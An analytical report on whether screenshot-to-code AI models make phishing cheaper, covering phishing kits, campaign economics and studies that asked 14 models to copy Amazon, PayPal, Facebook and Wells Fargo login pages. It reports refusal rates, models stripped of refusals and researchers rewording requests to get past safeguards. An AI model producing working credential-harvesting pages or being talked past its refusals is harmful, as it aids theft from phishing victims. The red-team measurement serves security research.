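# AI Models That Copy Login Pages and the Economics of Phishing Kits

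## Fake login pages, phishing kits and models that turn images into code

Phishing is tricking people into handing over passwords, codes or payment details by posing as someone they trust. A typical attempt starts with an email or text message that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a parcel company. The message links to a page that looks like the company's own login page, and whatever the visitor types there goes to a criminal. Collecting usernames and passwords this way is called credential harvesting.

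A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images as well as text as input and writes text or code. Such models can now write code that recreates a web page, including a login page, from a screenshot. Developers built this ability for designers and programmers. How much it helps criminals depends on where they got their fake pages before and on what else a phishing campaign needs.

Counts of phishing depend on the unit. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that gathers reports from its members and the public, counts each phishing site once, however many links lead to it. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) recorded 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first. Microsoft counts messages, and detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter. Neither figure measures the number of victims. APWG's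 count also includes only what people report, and some mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it.

The APWG reports for that quarter named 941 brands, half of which were attacked five times or fewer. Phishers keep making pages for small and regional targets as well as for famous ones. If cheap copying matters anywhere, it is likely to matter for the smaller targets, because a ready-made copy of an obscure company's login page is harder to find than one of PayPal's.

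### What a campaign needs

A phishing campaign that harvests credentials has five inputs:

1. A page that resembles the brand's login page, with a script behind it that records what visitors type.
2. An address and hosting, meaning a domain name and a server to put the page on. Ordinary companies supply much of this. In APWG's figures for the second quarter of 2026, Cloudflare accounted for 34% of the hosting of phishing sites and Amazon for 11%.
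3. Delivery of the lure, by email, text message, phone call or advertisement. Text-message phishing rose 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026. ZeroFox, a security company that contributes to the APWG report, saw threat activity in advertisements on Meta's platforms grow by 571%, though it published only the growth rate and no count.
4. Collection, which moves the stolen details from the fake page to the criminal.
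5. Use or sale of the account. Someone logs in and steals money or data, or sells the access to somebody who will.

One person rarely does all five. Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted in March 2026, captured passwords and session tokens, which a browser keeps as proof of a completed login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), Tycoon 2FA's customers used other illicit services for mass email, hosting and selling access. One was RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual computers until Microsoft disrupted it in January 2026.

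That month, the volume of email leading to Tycoon 2FA was 54% below December's. Microsoft thinks the loss of RedVDS may explain part of the drop, along with the usual lull after the holidays. The evidence is weak, because volume had already fallen sharply the month before. But if Microsoft is right, a campaign can stall when it loses an input unrelated to the fake login page.

### Kits and services

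As Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *PhishGen*, a convincing fake page used to require either web-development skill or a phishing kit. A phishing kit is a ready-made package of fake pages and supporting scripts that a buyer can put online. Researchers were already analyzing these kits in 2008.

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023, when image-to-code models were of little practical use. The kits therefore show fairly well what criminals had without AI.

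They found three main components in the kits. The first is a set of page templates, often several to a kit, which the developers revise as the real sites change their looks. The second is a channel that sends stolen details to the phisher, usually by email or through a messaging service. The third is a filter meant to show the page to victims and hide it from search engines and security companies. Not every kit had all three, and 284 of them (21.8%) had nothing to hide the page. The working parts were also very similar from kit to kit, and sometimes identical, which suggests that kit authors copy one another a great deal. A model that redraws a login page from a screenshot replaces only the templates, so the buyer still has to find the channel and the filter.

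Phishing-as-a-service is a subscription under which an operator supplies pages, hosting and support to other criminals. Microsoft explained in 2021 how this differs from a kit. A kit is a set of files, usually a single compressed archive, sold for a one-time payment, and the buyer sets up the website and buys the domain name. A subscriber pays the operator to build and run much or all of the campaign, and may do nothing but receive the stolen passwords.

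Under this arrangement, the operator receives every stolen password. Microsoft found operators who passed credentials to the paying customer and also kept them for their own use, a practice it calls double theft. A kit seller can do the same by adding code that secretly sends the credentials to a second destination. The two businesses overlap, and Microsoft describes the group behind Tycoon 2FA as both leasing infrastructure and selling kits.

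### When a copied page is enough

A stolen password alone can't open an account protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code or a device. A fake login page can collect the code too, but the criminal has to use it quickly. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the login rules from the US standards agency NIST, allows a code sent to a separate device to work only once and for at most ten minutes.

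Relay phishing gets around typed login codes. The attacker's server sits between the victim and the real site and passes the login through in real time, so security companies also call it adversary-in-the-middle phishing. The real site receives a correct password and a fresh code, and the attacker keeps the resulting session. The attacker doesn't need to copy the login page, because the server relays the real one. NIST explains that typed codes fail here because nothing ties a code entered by hand to the particular session in which it is used, so an impostor can pass it on.

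Tycoon 2FA worked this way, and Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) puts the reach of its customers' campaigns at more than 500,000 organisations a month. Relay services have not ended the demand for copied pages, at least so far. Tycoon 2FA came with page templates and realistic landing pages as well as the relay, so somebody still had to make pages that looked like Microsoft's or Google's.

Passkeys are a harder obstacle. A passkey is a login credential tied to the real site's address. Under WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, the user's device chooses the credential based on the domain name it is actually connected to, so it finds no match at a lookalike address, however convincing the page looks. NIST requires phishing-resistant logins to protect users without relying on their vigilance, a test that passkeys pass and passwords and typed codes fail.

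The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one. The survey figure is weak evidence of how many accounts are safe, because someone with one passkey may still type passwords into thirty other sites, and an account that can still be opened with just a password is as exposed as before. Copied login pages will therefore have many targets for some time.

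### Turning pictures into code

Screenshot-to-code means generating web page code from a picture of the page. The output is usually HTML, which sets out the content, and CSS, which controls its appearance. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. Given an image *I* and optional text *x*, a system produces code *c* so that either displaying *c* reproduces *I* or running *c* produces the behaviour that *I* implies.

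Turning a screenshot into code is difficult because the image shows the buttons and text but not the nested containers that hold them in place. The system has to recognise the parts, infer the hidden structure, plan the code and write it. The strongest recent systems then display their output, compare it with the original picture and revise it. A typical failure is a missing element, such as the "Buy" button on a shop page.

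Visual fidelity and function matter separately for phishing. Visual fidelity is how closely a copy resembles the original page. In tests, a functional page is a generated page that records the dummy credentials entered into it, and Ji and colleagues count a page as functional only if the whole chain works, from the form through the server to the attacker's side. A screenshot of a login page gives a lot of information about its appearance but almost none about its function, because it doesn't show where the form sends its contents. A model could do well on either and badly on the other.

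Copying a login page more closely can also work against the criminal, because it can make the brand easier to identify. Reference-based detectors identify the brand that a page shows and check whether the address belongs to that brand.

Screenshot-to-code models have routine but valuable uses. Without them, engineers must turn a design team's picture of a page into code by hand and redo the work whenever the design changes, often separately for the web, Android and iOS. Automating that step saves labour. *BigDocs* (2024), a training dataset for models that read documents and write code, lists web design automation, accessibility work and rapid prototyping among the applications. A company can also use a picture of its old site as the starting point when it moves to new software.

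Designers tend to begin with sketches and mock-ups, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScreenCoder*, and describing exact spacing and proportions in words is tedious. Many of the sites they design have login pages, so a model that rejected every image with a password box would produce many false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests.

### From WebSight to site builders

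Attempts to turn images into code go back at least to 2015, first with hand-written rules and then with small neural networks. By early 2024, general vision-language models could already write code from a screenshot, but training data pairing screenshots with their code was scarce. The 2024 models described below are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, released the first version of its WebSight dataset in January 2024, with 823,000 pairs of screenshots and HTML code. Hugging Face's *From screenshots to HTML code* (2024) says the aim was to speed up developers' work and make web development more accessible to people who cannot code. The second version, released two months later, had 2 million pairs, all made from invented pages. Laurençon, Tronchon and Sanh (2024) describe the method in *Unlocking the conversion of Web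 Screenshots into HTML Code*. One language model came up with website concepts, a second wrote a page for each, and a browser took the screenshots. The researchers had considered using real pages but decided they were too long, too cluttered and too dependent on outside files.

Sightseer, a model trained on the WebSight dataset, reproduced simple designs and even turned a handwritten sketch into a working page. It failed on complicated layouts and pages with a lot of text, and some of its buttons and images never appeared on screen. Most login pages are short, with a logo, two boxes and a button, so they are among the easier pages to reproduce, although a bank's can be crowded.

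*WebCode2M* (2024) used real web pages, an approach the WebSight team had rejected. It took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and stripped out redundant code before taking screenshots, which produced 2.56 million pairs of screenshots and code. *Web2Code* (2024) reworked WebSight and an older dataset, and added 60,000 newly generated pages.

In 2025 the emphasis of research moved from data to method. Jiang and colleagues found that vision-language models still dropped sidebars, got button text wrong and put headers below the content. In their system, one agent finds the parts of the page, a second plans the layout and a third writes the code. They also used its output to train an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run or modify it. A company's rules for its own hosted model do not bind people who run an open-weight model themselves. By mid-2026 Zhang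 and colleagues had counted 150 systems that turn images into some kind of code. Systems that check and revise their own output were the largest and fastest-growing group.

AI site builders, services that generate and usually host a website from a plain-language request, emerged alongside this research. Jiang and colleagues cite Bolt as an example of writing page code from such requests. Someone using a model that only writes code must still find an address and a server, while a site builder can supply the first two inputs of a campaign in one step. Hosting the page also gives the company behind the service a chance to inspect it and take it down, which the publisher of an open-weight model never gets.

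Criminals could buy copies of well-known login pages long before models could generate them. The useful measure is therefore marginal uplift, which is what a tool adds to what its user could already do. Researchers need to test whether models make copied pages cheaper or better than those criminals could already get, and whether that changes how much phishing succeeds. A better page might add very little if the address, the lure or the second login step is what limits a campaign.

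## What a fake page costs and how much of a campaign's cost it is

A phisher's expected profit from one campaign is roughly:

*profit = N × q × v − (P + H + D + K)*

Here *N* is the number of people who receive the lure, *q* is the share who submit their details, and *v* is what the phisher gets for each account. The costs are the page (*P*), the address and hosting (*H*), delivery (*D*) and cashing out (*K*), which means turning a stolen login into money that the bank can't take back. Some phishers sell the logins instead, which removes *K* and lowers *v*.

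A model that copies login pages lowers *P*, and an AI site builder may lower *H* as well. A model can raise *q* only if its copies fool more people than the copies phishers already had.

Cheaper pages can't save a phisher more than the page's share of a campaign's cost. If a campaign costs *C* in total and its page costs *P*, that share is *s* = *P*/*C*. Making the page free cuts the total to *C*(1 − *s*), so the same budget would cover 1/(1 − *s*) times as many campaigns. That is about 5% more if the page was 5% of the cost, and twice as many if it was half. Amdahl's law sets the same limit on the time saved by speeding up one part of a program.

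This limit applies only to campaigns the phisher could already have run. It doesn't cover a change in *q* or a brand that nobody sold a page for.

### A campaign at advertised prices

In January 2024, the security company Guardio published *Scammers Paradise*, a report that uses prices from online advertisements to work out the cost of recreating a phishing campaign against Bank of America customers. According to VPNOverview's account of the report, ready-made pages cost from $10 to more than $800, and details of 100,000 of the bank's customers cost $200. A whole campaign could cost as little as $230.

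If the $230 campaign used a $10 page, the page would be 4.3% of the cost and the $200 address list 87%, leaving $20 for everything else. A free page would reduce the total to $220. At the same price per address, the $10 saved would buy 5,000 more addresses, making the list 5% longer.

The saving looks just as small when measured in victims. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft reported in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that stolen logins sold for about 5% of the money in the account. At that rate, the login to an account holding $200 sells for $10, so the campaign needs 23 such logins to break even, or 22 if the page is free. Oest, Zhang and colleagues found in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) that at least 7.42% of visitors to the phishing pages they monitored gave up their credentials and later suffered fraud. If this campaign had the same success rate, about 310 visits from the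 100,000 addresses would cover its costs.

A more persuasive page could be worth much more to a phisher than a free one. If 100 people submitted their details, the phisher would take in $1,000. A page that persuaded 10% more people to submit would add $100, ten times what the phisher saves by not paying for the page. So if models affect *q*, that effect matters more than their effect on *P*.

The $230 also leaves out the phisher's own time. Counting 20 hours at $5 an hour would raise the total to $330 and cut the page's share to 3%.

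An $800 page would make up 78% of a campaign's cost if the other costs were still $220. But VPNOverview describes pages at that end of the market as including a way around two-factor authentication and automated account hijacking in real time, both of which a copy made from a screenshot lacks. If a $10 page already looks right, about $790 of the price pays for something other than appearance, and a screenshot-to-code model could replace only about 1% of this campaign's cost.

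### One kit, many sites

A kit is a fixed cost, so the more sites it serves, the less the page costs per site. Attackers still have to get an address for each new site and send each mailing.

In *Beneath the Phishing Scripts*, Lee, Hur and Kim (2024) collected 4,153 phishing kits and 2.4 million phishing pages over 18 months and matched the kits to the pages. Ji and colleagues, citing the study in PhishGen, report that kits with the same landing-page script appeared on an average of 46.92 domains. Spread over 47 domains, a $10 kit costs about 21 cents per domain and an $800 kit about $17.

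Those figures are based on one buyer running all 47 sites. If several buyers each paid for the kit, the cost per site would be higher, up to the full price if every site had a different owner. A $10 kit would therefore cost between 21 cents and $10 a site. Some phishers also get kits for free, which would lower the cost further.

The average may also mislead, because a few scripts that appear on thousands of domains would raise it well above the typical figure. A newer dataset gives a similar average, though. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) groups about 434,000 phishing pages into 11,377 clusters by how their scripts behave, an average of about 38 pages per cluster. A cluster is not a purchase, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many people paid.

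### What a model charges for a page

Ji and colleagues had 14 models generate copies of well-known login pages and recorded the cost. Among the models with a published price, Google's Gemini was the cheapest, averaging 0.2 cents a page, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most expensive, averaging 71 cents. Both versions are now old, so the figures are a rough guide to what a page costs today.

The owner of a generated page can copy the file to 47 sites, so comparing these prices directly with the 21 cents a domain for a cheap kit unfairly makes some models look more expensive than a kit.

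| Source of the page | Price, paid once | Price per site if one owner uses it on 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ready-made page | $10 | 21 cents |
| Expensive ready-made page | $800 | $17 |
| Cheapest priced model | 0.2 cents | under 0.01 cents |
| Dearest priced model | 71 cents | 1.5 cents |

On either basis, a generated page costs less than a bought one of the same kind, but the sums are tiny and the price excludes the cost of failed pages. Only about a third of the GPT-5 pages that displayed properly also recorded the dummy credentials, so each functional page cost about $2.10.

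Someone also has to check the generated pages. Ji and colleagues sent 9,383 of their roughly 30,000 pages back for another attempt because of faults such as missing brand elements and wrong layouts. Five minutes of checking by a person who earns $5 an hour costs 42 cents, far more than generating a page with the cheapest model. The phisher still needs everything else in the formula. Ji and colleagues deliberately left hosting, domain registration and takedowns out of their study.

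The saving could be much larger for brands that no kit covers, because attackers have to make those pages themselves. Suppose a developer would take two days, at $100 a day, to make a small credit union's login page. If the other costs stay at $220, the page accounts for 48% of the campaign's cost, and a model that makes it for less than a dollar nearly halves the total. The developer's $200 would also be hard to recover from a brand that phishers attack only five times.

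This example probably overstates how much the models help. Kit makers often clone the real page's code instead of rewriting it, and Ji and colleagues found kits with outdated styling rules carried over from the pages they had copied. Cloning a simple page may take an hour rather than two days. A phisher also can't count on buying a list of 100,000 customers of a small credit union, so delivery may cost more per victim there than for a big bank.

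### Why easier phishing can pay less

Cheap pages may bring in more phishers, but Herley and Florêncio (2008) argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* that more phishers do not steal more money overall. They compared phishing to fishing in open waters. Anyone may fish there, so boats keep arriving as long as a day's catch pays better than other work. Boats arrive even after the stock has started to shrink, because no single boat gains by holding back.

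In their model, phishers share a limited pool of money that they could steal. The pool refills over time, but more slowly as it nears its upper limit. Each theft shrinks the pool by the amount stolen and possibly by more, because victims tend to guard their remaining accounts more carefully. Over the long run, phishers can take only as much as the pool replaces. That amount is zero if nobody phishes, and also zero if everyone is a victim every day, because the pool is then empty. Between these extremes, it rises to a peak and then falls.

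New phishers join as long as the average take per hour exceeds what they could earn elsewhere, and nobody can keep them out. Entry stops when the total take equals the total cost, including the value of the phishers' time. At that point, according to Herley and Florêncio, the average phisher earns no more than he could in another low-skill job.

A made-up example shows what happens when phishing gets cheaper. Let the total take at effort *E* be *E* × (100 − *E*), a curve of the shape they assume. It peaks at 2,500 when *E* is 50. If a unit of effort costs 40, phishers stop entering at *E* = 60, where they take 2,400 and spend 2,400. If the cost halves to 20, they stop entering at *E* = 80, where they take and spend 1,600. Effort rises by a third and the money stolen falls by a third.

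A free page has a far smaller effect. If pages are 4% of the cost, making them free lowers the unit cost from 40 to 38.4. Effort then rises by about 3%, and the total take falls by about 1%.

The result holds only if phishing has passed its peak. If a unit of effort costs 70, entry stops short of the peak, at *E* = 30 with a take of 2,100, and cutting the cost to 60 raises the take to 2,400. The arithmetic doesn't support Herley and Florêncio's view that phishing could settle short of the peak only if something kept newcomers out or the whole business was hopeless. A costly form of phishing can be worth doing on a small scale but not on a large one. Mass email to bank customers may well be past its peak, but carefully researched attacks on particular companies may not be, so cheaper tools could increase losses from them.

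Herley and Florêncio also tried to check their account against data. They estimated that 0.37% of American web users typed a password into a phishing site each year and that half of those lost control of the account. With 165 million users and a median loss of $200, annual US losses came to $61 million, about a fiftieth of one widely quoted survey figure. Divided among the 113,000 participants another study had counted in underground markets, that would be about $540 each. The estimate is 18 years old, and they warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

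They answered the objection that phishing was too new to have settled down by noting that the excess profits of English privateers in the 1620s disappeared within four years. They answered the objection that crime carries extra risks with the example of low-level drug dealers, who earn little despite the danger.

A stronger objection is that a few skilled operators can get rich even if the average return is near the going wage. Herley and Florêncio themselves suggested that experienced phishers make money by selling services to hopeful beginners. Paul Moriarty (2009) also pointed out on a security mailing list that people in many developing countries can live quite well on less than the US minimum wage. This is consistent with the model, in which phishers with poor alternatives drive out those with better ones, but it means that low pay deters phishing less than it might seem to.

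A more convincing copy could also enlarge the pool of potential victims by fooling some of the people Herley and Florêncio assumed were too savvy to fall for phishing. Cheaper pages change only the cost of effort, which is another reason to consider price and quality separately.

Phishers' total takings are also a poor measure of harm. Costs to society are often hundreds of times what the criminals earn, according to *The Hidden Economy Behind Every Scam Email*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. Herley and Florêncio agreed that damage to trust in email and online commerce probably matters more than the stolen dollars. If they are right about the economics, cheaper pages could still do harm by increasing the number of attacks, even as phishers as a group grow poorer.

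### When cashing out is the limit

The profit formula assumes that the phisher can make money from every stolen account, but Florêncio and Herley's work on money mules casts doubt on that. A bank can reverse most online transfers once the customer reports them, so the thief sends the money through a mule, a recruit who receives it and forwards it by an irreversible method.

In their example, a thief steals $100 through a mule, who keeps $10 and sends him $90. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule, who ends up $90 poorer. The thief has in effect robbed the mule, so he is limited by how many mules he can recruit.

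If a phisher can empty at most *M* accounts, he earns on the smaller of *M* and *N* × *q* accounts. Once he has more stolen logins than he can use, a cheaper or better page brings in no more money. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, a small rise would not increase it.

They also pointed out that phishers choose accounts that are easy to empty. PayPal drew 40% of phishing sites in 2007, while the four largest US financial firms by assets under management together drew less than 1%, although they held far more money. At least one of the four, Fidelity, used only a username and password, so strong login security doesn't explain the difference.

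The low price of stolen logins is weaker evidence for a shortage of mules than it first appears. In an earlier paper, Florêncio and Herley offered another explanation, that buyers in underground markets pay little to anyone because they can't tell honest sellers from cheats. Their argument about mules also relies on US consumer protection rules and concerns bank accounts. A phisher who wants a company's email account doesn't need mules to read the messages. Florêncio and Herley (2011) again argued that emptying accounts is the hard part in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*

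### How a cybercrime business grows

A shortage of mules and an overfished pool stop growth at different points in the life of a criminal business. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, set out a fuller sequence, treating cybercriminals as people trying to build a start-up. The business goes through six stages:

1. Some infrastructure or opportunity makes the crime possible.
2. Newcomers have to overcome barriers to entry, such as skill or the lack of some resource.
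3. They look for ways to grow beyond the first experiments.
4. Bottlenecks slow that growth.
5. Defenders are absent or ineffective, so the business carries on.
6. Competition and the exhaustion of resources put a ceiling on it.

An image-to-code model mainly affects the second stage, by lowering the skill needed to make a page. The limits on phishing that Florêncio and Herley describe come later, in the fourth and sixth stages. Such models could therefore bring in many beginners without making any one beginner's operation much bigger.

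Even at the second stage the gain may be modest. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out that most cybercrime already uses scripts and website templates made by others. They argue that a new tool may cost more to use than an old one that already fits the business, and that much of the difficulty in growing comes from dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out. *Crime is boring* describes the same kind of work, much of it maintenance that cybercrime businesses hand to poorly paid contractors. Models that help with that work could matter more than models that copy pages.

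Criminals also can't raise outside investment, so they have to grow out of their profits. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at Cambridge, Anderson compared a cybercrime gang to a tech start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". An $800 outlay may therefore keep out a beginner even if it is a small share of a large operation's costs, while a $10 outlay keeps out hardly anyone.

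The six stages can help identify where a new tool might help, but not how much. Anderson and colleagues developed them from case studies, and the framework has no numbers that would show which stage is limiting a given crime. Someone could use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards, by pointing to a bottleneck if phishing didn't grow or a new pathway if it did. The stages also describe businesses that want to expand. A person who copies one employer's login page to get into one colleague's email doesn't need to scale up, and for him the barrier to entry may be the only one that matters.

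The ceiling at the sixth stage may also rise. If cheap pages let phishers imitate thousands of small brands whose customers have seen little phishing, a phishing business that has run out of victims at the big banks can find new ones among those customers.

### Predictions

Researchers can test this reasoning by comparing phishing across brands or types of attack over the same period. A simple before-and-after comparison won't be enough, because models improved gradually while phishing services were also changing.

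1. **Phishers will copy more little-known brands.** These are the pages that cost most to make relative to the rest of the campaign. The number of brands under attack should rise, especially those that phishers attack only a few times. APWG's 941 brands for the second quarter of 2026 are a possible baseline, though better reporting would also raise the count.

2. **Phishers will replace pages faster after a takedown, but not by much.** A kit owner can already put the same files on a new server, and AEI describes one operation that registered 17,590 domains in eight hours. Models would help more where defenders recognise the old files. Successive pages for a brand should then have less code in common. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit, so there is plenty of room for a fall.

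3. **Static kits will get cheaper than kits with real-time features.** Models compete with the appearance of a kit and do little to replace the rest. The cheapest pages already sell for $10, so the fall should be easier to see in the middle of the market. Steady prices would not disprove the prediction, since sellers may use models to cut their own costs and keep the difference.

4. **Little will change where relay phishing dominates.** Relays need no copied page, so growth should be concentrated among brands whose accounts open with a password alone. If fake pages multiply just as fast for brands that require a second login step, something other than cheap copying is probably responsible.

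5. **Stolen logins will get cheaper while losses rise more slowly.** This should happen if cashing out is the bottleneck, because phishers would be adding to a supply that thieves already can't use up. If losses rise in step with the number of stolen logins, Florêncio and Herley's argument about mules no longer holds, and cheap pages matter more than it implies.

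## Controlled tests of models asked to copy login pages

A cheap page is no use to a phisher if visitors notice that it looks wrong or if it fails to record the passwords they type. Researchers have tested for both faults by asking models to copy well-known login pages and examining the results.

*From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers asked for ordinary fake login pages and seven kinds of more elaborate phishing page. Three coders scored the appearance of 80 pages from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 and checked whether each page had every requested function.

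GPT-4 did best, with about half its pages scoring above 4, while four-fifths of Bard's scored about 2.8 or less. For ordinary login pages, GPT-4 and Claude produced working pages in all ten attempts, GPT-3.5 in nine and Bard in eight. The team also put 160 harmless model-made pages online, alongside 160 based on human-made phishing pages, and found no significant difference in how many anti-phishing tools flagged them.

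The scores for function probably overstate how well the pages worked. Ji and colleagues point out that the coders confirmed the parts were present, but nobody ran the pages to see whether a submitted password was received.

### A larger test

Ji and colleagues designed PhishGen, the source of the model prices above, to run the pages as well as look at them. They tested 14 models. The four commercial ones were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, a Gemini model from Google and Meta's Llama 4. Six others were open-source, and four were "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered an open model so that it rarely refuses anything. These labels are a little loose, since Llama 4 is an open-weight model that the researchers used through an online service.

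The models were asked to copy the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, an American bank. Each request used some combination of a written description, a screenshot of the real page and the real page's HTML. With seven combinations and 74 versions of each, each of the ten models that accept images received 518 requests per brand. The uncensored models accept only text, so each received the four combinations without a screenshot, or 296 requests per brand. They received this set twice, the second time with the word "phishing" in the request. In total, the models received 30,192 requests and produced 28,121 pages that displayed properly.

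The researchers recruited 61 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each person saw 16 pairs of images, with the real login page beside a generated one, and rated how similar they looked from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The researchers did not tell them which pages were fake or that a model had made them.

To test whether each page worked, software opened it, typed in dummy credentials, submitted them and then looked for them in a file. Finally, the researchers compared the generated pages with 64 real phishing kits for the same four brands, chosen from a collection of 4,409 kits dating from 2021 to 2025.

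### How close the copies came

The average rating was 2.02, which is "slightly similar" on the raters' scale. Commercial models averaged 2.64, open-source models 1.84 and uncensored models 1.66, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 3.05 ("moderately similar") across the four brands and 3.50 for Amazon. Wells Fargo's crowded page was the hardest to copy, averaging about 1.7 compared with 2.0 to 2.2 for the other three.

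These averages call for some caution because the raters often disagreed and each combination of model and brand received only ten or eleven ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.54. Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.667.

How Ji and colleagues chose the pages matters more. They had GPT-5 sort a large pool into tiers of similarity, then drew evenly from the tiers. This made unusually good pages from weak models and unusually bad pages from strong models more likely to be selected than in a random draw. That may be why GPT-5's Amazon pages received 3.00, the second-highest score for that brand, although fewer than 8% of them contained Amazon's name. The figure of 2.02 therefore does not estimate the quality of a typical page. It is an even poorer guide to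 the best pages, which matter most because a phisher can discard the rest.

Models made better copies when they received a screenshot. Those pages averaged 2.35 to 2.54, depending on what else the request contained, compared with 1.35 to 2.07 for pages made without one. The lowest average was for requests that included the real page's HTML but no screenshot. Part of this gap comes from the choice of models, because the four uncensored models never received a screenshot and were poor at reproducing a page's appearance anyway.

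Across all the models, recognition software found the brand's logo in 30.2% of the pages made with a screenshot and 13.1% of those made without one. A fairer comparison counts only the ten models that accept images, which raises the second figure to 17.7%. The difference is then smaller but still considerable.

The software found a logo in 42.2% of kits and 18.2% of all generated pages. Brand names in text were common in both (90.6% and 84.4%). Kit makers usually include the original image file, while a model has to redraw the logo in code.

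The software probably missed Wells Fargo logos, which made the logo figures too low for both kits and generated pages. It found no Wells Fargo logo in any kit or generated page, but a logo-based phishing detector flagged nine of the 19 Wells Fargo kits. For the other three brands, the shares are 60% for kits and 24% for generated pages. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 85% on those brands, so it reproduced logos more often than the kits did.

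Ji and colleagues did not have people rate pages from phishing kits, so we don't know how those pages would have scored against generated ones. A kit page copied from an old version of the real page might not have scored well either.

A program that scores text and structure but ignores styling compared the HTML of the generated pages and the kits with that of the real pages. Both groups scored between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. People who looked at the generated pages called them slightly similar to the real ones. Automatic scores can evidently be very high for pages that wouldn't fool an attentive person, so a benchmark that relies on them can overstate how convincing the pages are.

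Pages from the same model also tended to look alike. On average, 73% of a model's screenshots fell into its largest group of near-identical images, and for GPT-4.1 on Amazon the figure was 98%. The kits were much more varied, so a phisher who switches from kits to a single model may give defenders less variety to deal with.

### How many pages worked

Of the pages that displayed properly, 10,889 (38.7%) were functional. That average depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Ten of the 14 were small, and the four uncensored ones count twice because they went through their requests twice.

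| Class of model | Requests refused | Average similarity (1 to 5) | Functional pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (4 models) | 6.1% | 2.64 | 69.7% |
| Open-source (6 models) | 3.7% | 1.84 | 28.8% |
| Uncensored (4 models) | 0.1% | 1.66 | 24.4% |
| All 14 | 3.2% | 2.02 | 38.7% |

Three of the commercial models did far better than the average: GPT-4.1 at 89.7%, Llama 4 at 79.1% and Gemini at 70.9%. GPT-5 reached only 33.6%. The combined rate for all models other than the top three was 27%.

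The researchers found a working destination for the stolen details in 37 of the 64 kits, or 57.8%, and concluded that three models had overtaken the kits. That comparison understates how well the kits work because it counts 13 uncheckable kits as failures. Their developers had left the destination blank for the buyer to fill in, which is hardly a defect. The other 14 were broken. Of the 51 kits that the researchers could check, 73% worked. Gemini falls just short of that, and Llama 4 is a few points ahead, a small margin for a sample of 51 kits. Only GPT-4.1 clearly beats the kits.

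A phishing page also has to both resemble the original and work, but the study reports the two separately. A functional page could be a bare form with no sign of the brand. The share of pages that were both functional and a good likeness is unknown, though it can't be higher than 38.7%. It was presumably highest for GPT-4.1, which led on both measures.

Time was not much of a constraint. Gemini, the cheapest of the priced models, took 22 seconds per page, and GPT-5, the most expensive, took 93. Their pages were of similar length, so the 350-fold difference in cost is surprising, and the cost recorded for GPT-5 may be unreliable. Across all 14 models, the average time per page ranged from 6 seconds to about 6 minutes. Including failed attempts, Gemini needed about half a minute and 0.3 cents per functional page, and GPT-5 needed over four and a half minutes.

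The researchers used software to test every page and find out which ones worked. A beginner without similar software might put a page online without realizing that it doesn't collect passwords.

### Willingness and competence

The uncensored models in these tests answered 99.9% of requests, but their pages received the lowest ratings and about three-quarters of them did not work. The commercial models refused more often but produced much better pages when they did answer. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model's willingness to copy a login page is separate from its ability to do so, and that practical risk depends on both.

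The first half of that claim is convincing, since removing refusals from a weak model doesn't teach it to write better code. But the tests can't show how a strong uncensored model would perform, because the uncensored models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and couldn't see images. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to small models.

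Refusals varied by both brand and model. The table shows the four models that refused most often and the average for all 14. It excludes the second round of requests to the uncensored models.

| Requests refused | Amazon | Facebook | PayPal | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.4% | 12.4% | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
| Phi | 7.5% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
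| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 0% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| All 14 models | 2.7% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 6.3% |

Models refused to copy the payment company's and the bank's login pages more often than the shop's and the social network's. That caution is sensible, but it means a brand's protection depends on how strongly a model associates its name with money. Ji and colleagues worry that attackers will switch to brands that trigger fewer refusals. Those could easily include small credit unions, which the researchers didn't test.

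The researchers reworded many of their requests to get past safeguards, so these refusal rates are for a persistent user. The models would probably refuse blunt requests more often.

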